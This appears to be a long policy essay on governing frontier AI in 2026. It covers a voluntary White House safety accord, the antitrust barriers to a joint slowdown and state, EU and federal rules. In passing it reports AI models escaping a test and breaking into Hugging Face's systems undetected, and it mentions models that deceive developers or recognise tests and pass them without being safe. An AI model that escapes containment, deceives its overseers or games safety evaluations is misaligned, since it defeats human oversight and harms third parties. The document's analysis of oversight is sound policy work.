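Suppose a model escapes from a test and the monitoring software misses it. The internal team should notice the gap. If the team is too close to the project to notice or object, the outside evaluator has another chance to catch it, and someone other than the managers who want to launch the model should tell the board committee. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring had reached independent directors instead of executives, the company might have acted.

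The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But the accord sets no deadline for building the four layers and appoints nobody to judge whether a company has built them. It also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

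The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. It includes a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan, since a company could comply by having an auditor visit occasionally. The regular meetings might eventually produce the common standards in the second step. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

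In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire a friendly auditor, show it one model for two days, send the result to its board and truthfully say that it had all four layers. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

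One argument for the accord is that six companies can start building these controls at once, while an international agreement might take years and never arrive. The signatories' commitments apply whether or not a law requires the same things, and the text doesn't prevent stricter rules later. These are good reasons not to wait for a treaty before doing anything, but they are a weaker reply to Wheeler, because Congress could require outside audits of American companies without waiting for China. The accord could also delay the enforcement it needs if politicians treat it as a reason not to legislate.

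The accord requires the most change from the companies that had done the least for safety. Before signing, OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt releases, and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators. But xAI had received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer. If xAI now gets an independent evaluator and a board committee that can question Musk, the accord will have achieved something that the "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, had not.

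### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic made the clearest moves towards restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both companies arranged for outside evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research and delayed its next model by six weeks.

All three leading developers also released new flagship models. Google DeepMind opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers got a new flagship two to seven weeks later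 than planned.

The autumn releases did not break any agreement, since the leaders had called for a joint slowdown but nobody had set a joint limit. The releases are also weak evidence that the September statements were empty. Without a joint limit, a sincere developer waiting for its rivals will behave much like an insincere one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer would slow down if the others did. If a sincere developer would still release a model that autumn nine times out of ten, and an insincere one would always do so, seeing the release lowers the observer's estimate only to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

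The acts of restraint are not much more informative. Even if OpenAI had no interest in pacing, it had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's faults would have annoyed customers. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain commercially. But if research continues during those six weeks, the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, as Lifland estimated.

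Releases are also a crude measure of pace. Much of the work on a model released in November happens months earlier, so a company that slowed its research in mid-September could still have released many models that autumn. It could also stop releasing models but keep improving them internally, which would look like restraint to customers while the most dangerous work continued. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is a more direct measure, but it mostly covers the months before Amodei's essay, so a slowdown that began in September would show up only in later measurements.

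Public agreement among the chief executives did not produce a common limit that autumn. Amodei had warned that they would need government help to set one, and the government brought them together only to sign an accord without a limit. In November he proposed specific limits, but as legislation. Until the developers agree on a number, such as a maximum amount of computing power for capability research or a minimum wait between models, nobody can say whether any of them has kept to the agreement.

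### Holding back findings about encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic had more success with a narrower problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, including bank accounts and private messages. Both companies told the US government. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

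The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. It also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, but he could not establish whether all the companies complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

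On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both planned to move their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

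They did not announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement is evidence of coordinated secrecy, and perhaps of narrower research.

Szilard tried to get physicists to keep quiet in a similar way in 1939, but failed because one French team refused. This time both companies known to have found the weaknesses kept quiet for months. They gave up little by doing so, since neither was selling the discovery and both depend on the same encryption as everyone else. They could also deal with one government agency instead of trusting each other directly. A limit on capability research has none of these advantages. It would cost both companies money and hold back the products they compete with.

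Secrecy also protects the public only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies had already found such flaws independently, which suggests that others could too, and they acknowledged that developers outside the United States are also doing research. The time they gained is useful mainly because it lets banks, governments and software companies change their encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to do so quickly, and eight large technology companies backed the call.

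Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, connected the episode with the September agreement, saying that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The accord's four layers do not require anyone to withhold research. But even without penalties, the accord let Clayton publicly hold the companies to their general promise to develop technology safely.

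VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." If he is right, some of the restraint that companies presented as voluntary may have followed government pressure, and some models may have stayed off the market without any announcement. Rivals would then have misleading evidence about whether a competitor would slow down by choice.

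## Does competition law let developers coordinate?

When Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in September, he warned that rivals could not freely discuss one. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids companies from agreeing on how hard to compete, and an agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks like an agreement to compete less.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 American courts have read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*). The plaintiff then only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and their reasons don't matter.

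Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason." The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damage they caused, and executives who join a clear-cut cartel can go to prison for up to ten years.

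### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

If three cement makers agree to each cut output by a tenth, the price of cement rises and all three can earn more. AI developers who agree to slow down may sell as many subscriptions as before, but their customers get a weaker model for the same price, and each developer can spend less on research without fear of losing customers to the others.

It would be hard to tell whether developers had agreed on a common pace for safety or for profit. In Gan's model of the race, the common pace that maximised the companies' joint profit, as a cartel would try to do, also sharply cut the chance of catastrophe.

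The US government has treated a joint delay of new technology as a conspiracy before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, partly by agreeing to install it only on a shared date. The carmakers settled that year without a trial. They had allegedly delayed a safer product, while AI developers would be delaying a more dangerous one, but in both cases the agreement relieves each company of the fear that a rival will introduce the technology first.

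No American court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI. Judges usually reserve the *per se* rule for restraints they know well, so they might apply the rule of reason to an agreement this new. That would help the developers less than it seems, because the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself endangers public safety.

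### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that price competition made buildings less safe, without deciding whether it did. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could argue that an agreement promoted competition but not that competition itself was harmful. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

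The developers' main argument for slowing down is that competition makes them neglect safety, which is very similar to the argument the engineers lost with. They could try to argue instead that coordination benefits competition. For example, customers who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one may avoid both, so a common safety test could help safe models sell. This argument supports common tests reasonably well but only weakly supports a cap on research, since customers don't need slower progress to compare the models already on sale.

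The case isn't a perfect match. The engineers' ban concerned price, and the Court accepted that some professional rules can regulate and promote competition. Also, most of the people harmed by an escaped AI system would never have bought anything from its developer, so competition on safety can't protect them as it might protect a customer. But the Court knew that a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer, and it left that problem to Congress.

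### From incident reports to release dates

Developers' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. The table ranks types of agreement by risk in the United States, but only roughly, because the courts have not tested most of them.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting past incidents and attack methods | Low | Reveals little about prices or future products |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Improves safety tests, but may expose unreleased products |
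| Pooling computing power for safety research | Low to moderate | Can produce research that neither company would do alone |
| Writing a common safety standard | Moderate | Helps customers compare models, but can shut out rivals |
| Promising each other to release nothing that fails the standard | Moderate to high | Takes the release decision away from each company |
| Pausing together, or capping capability research | High | Directly limits innovation |
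| Agreeing on a release date | Very high | Removes competition to be first |

A restriction is easier to defend when a useful joint project depends on it. Two developers who write a safety test together might agree not to train their models on its questions. The agreement limits what each can do, but the test would be worthless without it. Lawyers call such a restriction ancillary. A restriction that supports no joint project is "naked," and a bare promise to research more slowly comes close to that.

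The low-risk exchanges have some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A developer's warning to its competitors about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards is similar. The legal risk rises if they also discuss launch plans when they meet to share such warnings.

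Companies can use safety standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted 394 to 390 to keep plastic pipe out of the association's electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld its win in 1988. A standard for frontier AI could also shut out competitors if the leading developers wrote tests that only they could afford.

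Alaga and Schuett preferred a shared auditor for coordinating a pause. Developers would not need to talk directly, but some legal risk would remain because courts can find a conspiracy among companies that communicate only through a go-between. An auditor could safely tell each developer whether its own model had passed, but telling every developer when the others planned to launch would be much riskier.

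### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if the companies improve their products more slowly. They are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

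In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. Unlike most antitrust plaintiffs, who have to look for evidence of a secret deal, they rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and their complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

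The plaintiffs rely particularly on the executives' statements about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

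The companies can contest the claim of an unlawful agreement on several grounds. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough alone. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion and promises nothing. None of the four companies announced a limit, so it is hard to say what any agreement required. Altman's remark may refer to steps that each company can lawfully take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work. But joint work on safety tests would be far easier to defend than joint work on pace, and his account does not mention SpaceXAI.

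To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show harm, which is hard after an autumn in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models. Suppose they could show that ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months, and that the slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $6, for a total of $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. These companies could afford to pay that. A court order forbidding them to discuss the pace of development would do much more to hinder any future slowdown, and to get one the plaintiffs need only show that an illegal agreement threatens to harm them.

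After the engineers' case, the plaintiffs don't need to dispute that AI is dangerous, and they don't claim that the companies are faking their concern about safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

The lawsuit appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on its main theory by early December 2026. Even if it fails, it may make developers more careful about what they say. Public reassurance is valuable in a stag hunt, but clearer and more specific reassurance is also stronger evidence of an agreement. A chief executive who says "we will cap our research at 15% if our rivals do" builds more trust than one who endorses a general direction, but also takes a much larger legal risk.

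### Getting permission under existing law

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan and supplies documents, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. Officials can speed up this process, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic they promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days.

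A favourable letter does not bind a court, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* case. It suits companies whose arrangement is probably legal already and who mainly want to know that the government agrees. General guidance has the same limits but helps companies that haven't asked for a letter. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that rivals sometimes need to work together.

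Congress has given joint research more solid protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies both agencies can be made to pay only actual damages, which would be $60 million instead of $180 million in the example above. Two developers could use the act to build a shared set of safety tests. But the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause or a cap on capability research would. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to bodies that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

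The Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out a voluntary agreement. The government can invite companies to make such an agreement if it finds a possible threat to national defence. The attorney general must first conclude that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

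The government made such an agreement with medical suppliers in 2020 so that rivals could coordinate the production and distribution of scarce equipment during the pandemic. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which an escaped swarm of AI agents could plausibly threaten. But officials have mostly used the act to increase production. Using it to slow production would be new, and someone would probably challenge it in court.

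Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. That seems right for tests, warnings and standards. But only the Defense Production Act looks strong enough to cover a limit on the pace of development, and the companies can't invoke it without the government.

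### The European exception

American developers sell their models in Europe, so European law also applies to any agreements among them that affect competition there. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that limit "technical development." In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

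Article 101(3) provides an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies don't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

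The Commission has accepted a social benefit under this test. In 2000 it approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Developers could similarly argue that a slowdown that prevents a catastrophe benefits their customers along with everyone else.

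The first and third conditions would be the hardest to meet. It is hard to argue that slower research promotes technical progress, unless the companies can show that it would prevent a disaster that set the whole field back. European rules on joint research, which Felstead quotes in support of collaboration, list "a quicker launch" of new products among the expected benefits to consumers. The companies would also have to show why tests and safeguards wouldn't be enough without a limit on pace. The fourth condition may be easier, because the Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements allow an agreement to cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on something important, such as price.

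Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions of the European test, and prove it if challenged. Developers can therefore make the safety argument that American courts would probably refuse to hear, but they cannot know in advance whether it will succeed.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Felstead's case for having competition law accommodate work on safety rests on both the law itself and companies' fear of it. Even if a safety project is legal, the possibility of an investigation may put companies off. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain what coordination they would permit. Felstead expects developers that work together on safety to keep competing on their other strengths.

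Lawfare suggests that Congress could amend the laws on joint ventures or copy its 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. That exemption doesn't protect price-fixing or the exchange of plans for future competition. An AI version would cover warnings about incidents and attacks, but probably not launch dates or research budgets. Congress could also let an exemption lapse, as it did with the cybersecurity law for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

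Senators had tried to go further before the September statements. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The exemption had not become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." On 15 September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that he thought the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors.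 He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

The administration appears to share the suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. This is much broader than the waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. The Justice Department's antitrust division does not seem to have set out a formal position since September. In April its acting head, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

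Ferguson's worry is reasonable. The companies asking for permission are the ones that would gain most from keeping others out, and exemptions tend to last. Congress gave insurers one in 1945 and didn't narrow it for health insurance until 2021. But he was judging the companies' motives, and an exemption could be a good idea even if they request it out of self-interest. Congress could limit it to certain subjects, require officials to attend the talks, require any agreements to be published, and set an early expiry date. These terms would make an exemption much less attractive to companies that mainly wanted protection from competition.

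In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby group in America, asked antitrust experts whether competition law lets AI developers coordinate. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some thought existing law was enough, and one of them suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting body. Another expert wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without either. One warned that companies had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

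The experts disagreed most sharply about the engineers' case. One objected to letting agencies or courts weigh lost competition against safety at all, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled it out and because people would soon demand the same treatment for other social goals. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. Another agreed that the agencies should issue guidance but wished for more confidence in the agencies' current leaders.

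The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for sharing information about incidents and testing models. Guidance isn't enough for a joint limit on the pace of development, because it can't stop a subscriber from suing or make a court accept a defence that the Supreme Court has rejected. Such a limit therefore needs an exemption more than the other arrangements do, and critics trust it least.

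### When the government sets the limit

Developers would not need an exemption if the government imposed the limit itself. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and companies that obey the same law have not thereby agreed with each other. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rent control. The city could set rent levels without making landlords part of a conspiracy, even though landlords who agreed among themselves on the same levels would be fixing prices.

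Developers can also lobby together for such a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability, even when the law they seek would hurt their competitors. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to act, therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a private agreement with the same aim.

Informal encouragement from officials does not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices by buying surplus supplies argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval could not give the companies immunity. The White House Accord would probably not protect developers either if they used its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace. The 60-to-90-day wait that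 Amodei proposed in November would avoid this problem because he asked for it as legislation, which each developer could obey without a promise from its rivals.

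## What can governments require of developers?

A law binds even companies that would never have signed an agreement. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The code offers developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show by other means that it does. If the code had been a pact between developers, Meta would have had no duties under it after refusing to sign, and the others would have had a reason to leave.

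Governments can also punish developers that break the law. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. If launching a month early is worth $100 million to a developer, and regulators prove half of all violations, a fine has to exceed $200 million before waiting becomes the better choice. A regulator that can block the launch doesn't have to work out the right fine, because it can prevent the developer from gaining the $100 million.

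### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It targets developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
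| California, SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
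| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A third state law, SB 315, has passed in Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups it with the other two because all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

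SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and California's attorney general can fine them for failing to follow it, so the promises in it are no longer voluntary. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore doesn't penalize a developer for openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

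The EU's duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. None of the three state laws relies on powers like these. EU fines can also be much larger than those under the state laws. A fine of 3% of 2024 revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be about $10.5 billion, since it took in about $350 billion that year.

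Both systems use the computing power spent on training to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. It is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses for each piece of text) times the number of pieces of text it trains on. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴. This is about a third of the threshold for the EU's higher tier and a thirtieth of California's threshold, yet the model competed with the best American models of the time.

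### A year of disclosure in California

SB 53 follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which is a response to something like Collingridge's dilemma. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and uses that evidence to write better rules later.

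In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address AI that fully automates AI research. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law, so it is better evidence of these gaps than of whether companies now behave more carefully.

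The gap in incident reporting is easy to see in the text of the law. A "critical safety incident" has to involve one of four things:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
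- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour

When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The fourth item comes closest to covering the incident, but a lawyer could argue about every part of it. So California may not have clearly required OpenAI to report the incident that did most to change developers' minds about slowing down.

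Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The principles come from the analysis's own framework, and a law meant to gather evidence would score poorly on most such lists. But the analysis raises a fair question about whether disclosure can deal with a catastrophic risk at all. It can if somebody acts on what companies disclose, but nothing in SB 53 lets California stop a training run or a launch, however alarming the report.

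Some legislators now want to go further. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several new AI bills, including AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27* that AB 1 brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally. If the bill passes, a light law will have led to a stricter one, roughly as the designers of the "trust but verify" approach hoped. That will have taken more than a year, while developers now release new flagship models every few months.

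### Treating models like aircraft

An airliner's manufacturer must show a regulator that the design is safe before the plane can carry passengers, and the regulator can ground it later. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the US government treat frontier models similarly. A qualified third party would test models above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

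He wanted to limit this power to those four risks and to add protections against political favouritism. The worry about favouritism is reasonable, because an official who can block a model for any reason could reward a friendly company or punish a critical one. VandeHei's account of models that the administration quietly rejected suggests that officials already have some of this discretion, without published rules. A statute could make the government's influence more predictable as well as stronger.

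The comparison with aircraft makes the AI tests look more reliable than they are. Engineers know a great deal about why wings fail, and a wing behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Tests for loss of control are much newer, and a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe. Amodei himself limits the comparison to the present stage. He writes that AI may need more aggressive regulation if it comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

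By 30 November he was proposing more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants in any federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model.
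3. Every frontier developer admits evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The most important change is in the second principle. The June version let the government block a release, and the November version also lets it block training and internal use, subject to a defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. On the fifth principle, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes capability thresholds beyond which a developer could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei gives no figures for these thresholds, but he suggests 60 to 90 days for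 the waiting period. Parekh thinks he is the first head of a frontier developer to propose such a rule.

Amodei argues for binding rules because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That follows if a single escaped system could do enormous damage, since five careful companies can't prevent the harm done by a careless sixth. A law that misses one capable developer would fail for the same reason, so the thresholds for who is covered matter as much as the duties the law imposes.

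### Duties, bans and principles

Most of the other proposals from 2026 differ in what they would let the government do and how early.

| Proposal | What it would do | Earliest stage it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's Senate bill | Require safety tests | Release |
| Draft by Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Release |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development |
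| California's SB 27 | Cap computing power for research and delay the use of new models in it | Development |

A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable precautions without listing them. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft includes one. Courts can apply such a duty to faults that no legislator foresaw, but they usually do so after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. If a disaster costs $2 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion, three quarters of the damage never enters its calculations. Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability alongside regulation, and doesn't want compliance with an AI law to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

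Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). One advantage of a ban over testing is that nobody has to judge whether a system far more capable than people is safe. But it is hard to decide what the ban should cover. If it covers only AI that already exceeds human ability in everything, it comes too late. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill therefore also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, and objected that this would criminalise AI already in use. A narrower ban on AI building its own successors, which Casar has since called a priority, would be easier to defend, though someone would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

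Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered a framework instead of a bill. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. The framework may matter more from January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Cantwell would normally become the committee's chair.

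In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Such broad opposition leaves a bill with few people willing to fight for it, though it can also be a sign of a sensible compromise.

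Governments seem to need rules for both AI models and their uses, though some people would regulate the uses more. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. Howell does not ask for one set of rules to replace the other. A bank regulator knows more than an AI developer about which mistakes could bring down a bank. But no rule on how customers use AI would have protected Hugging Face, because it wasn't a customer for the models that broke into its systems.

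### Licensed private regulators

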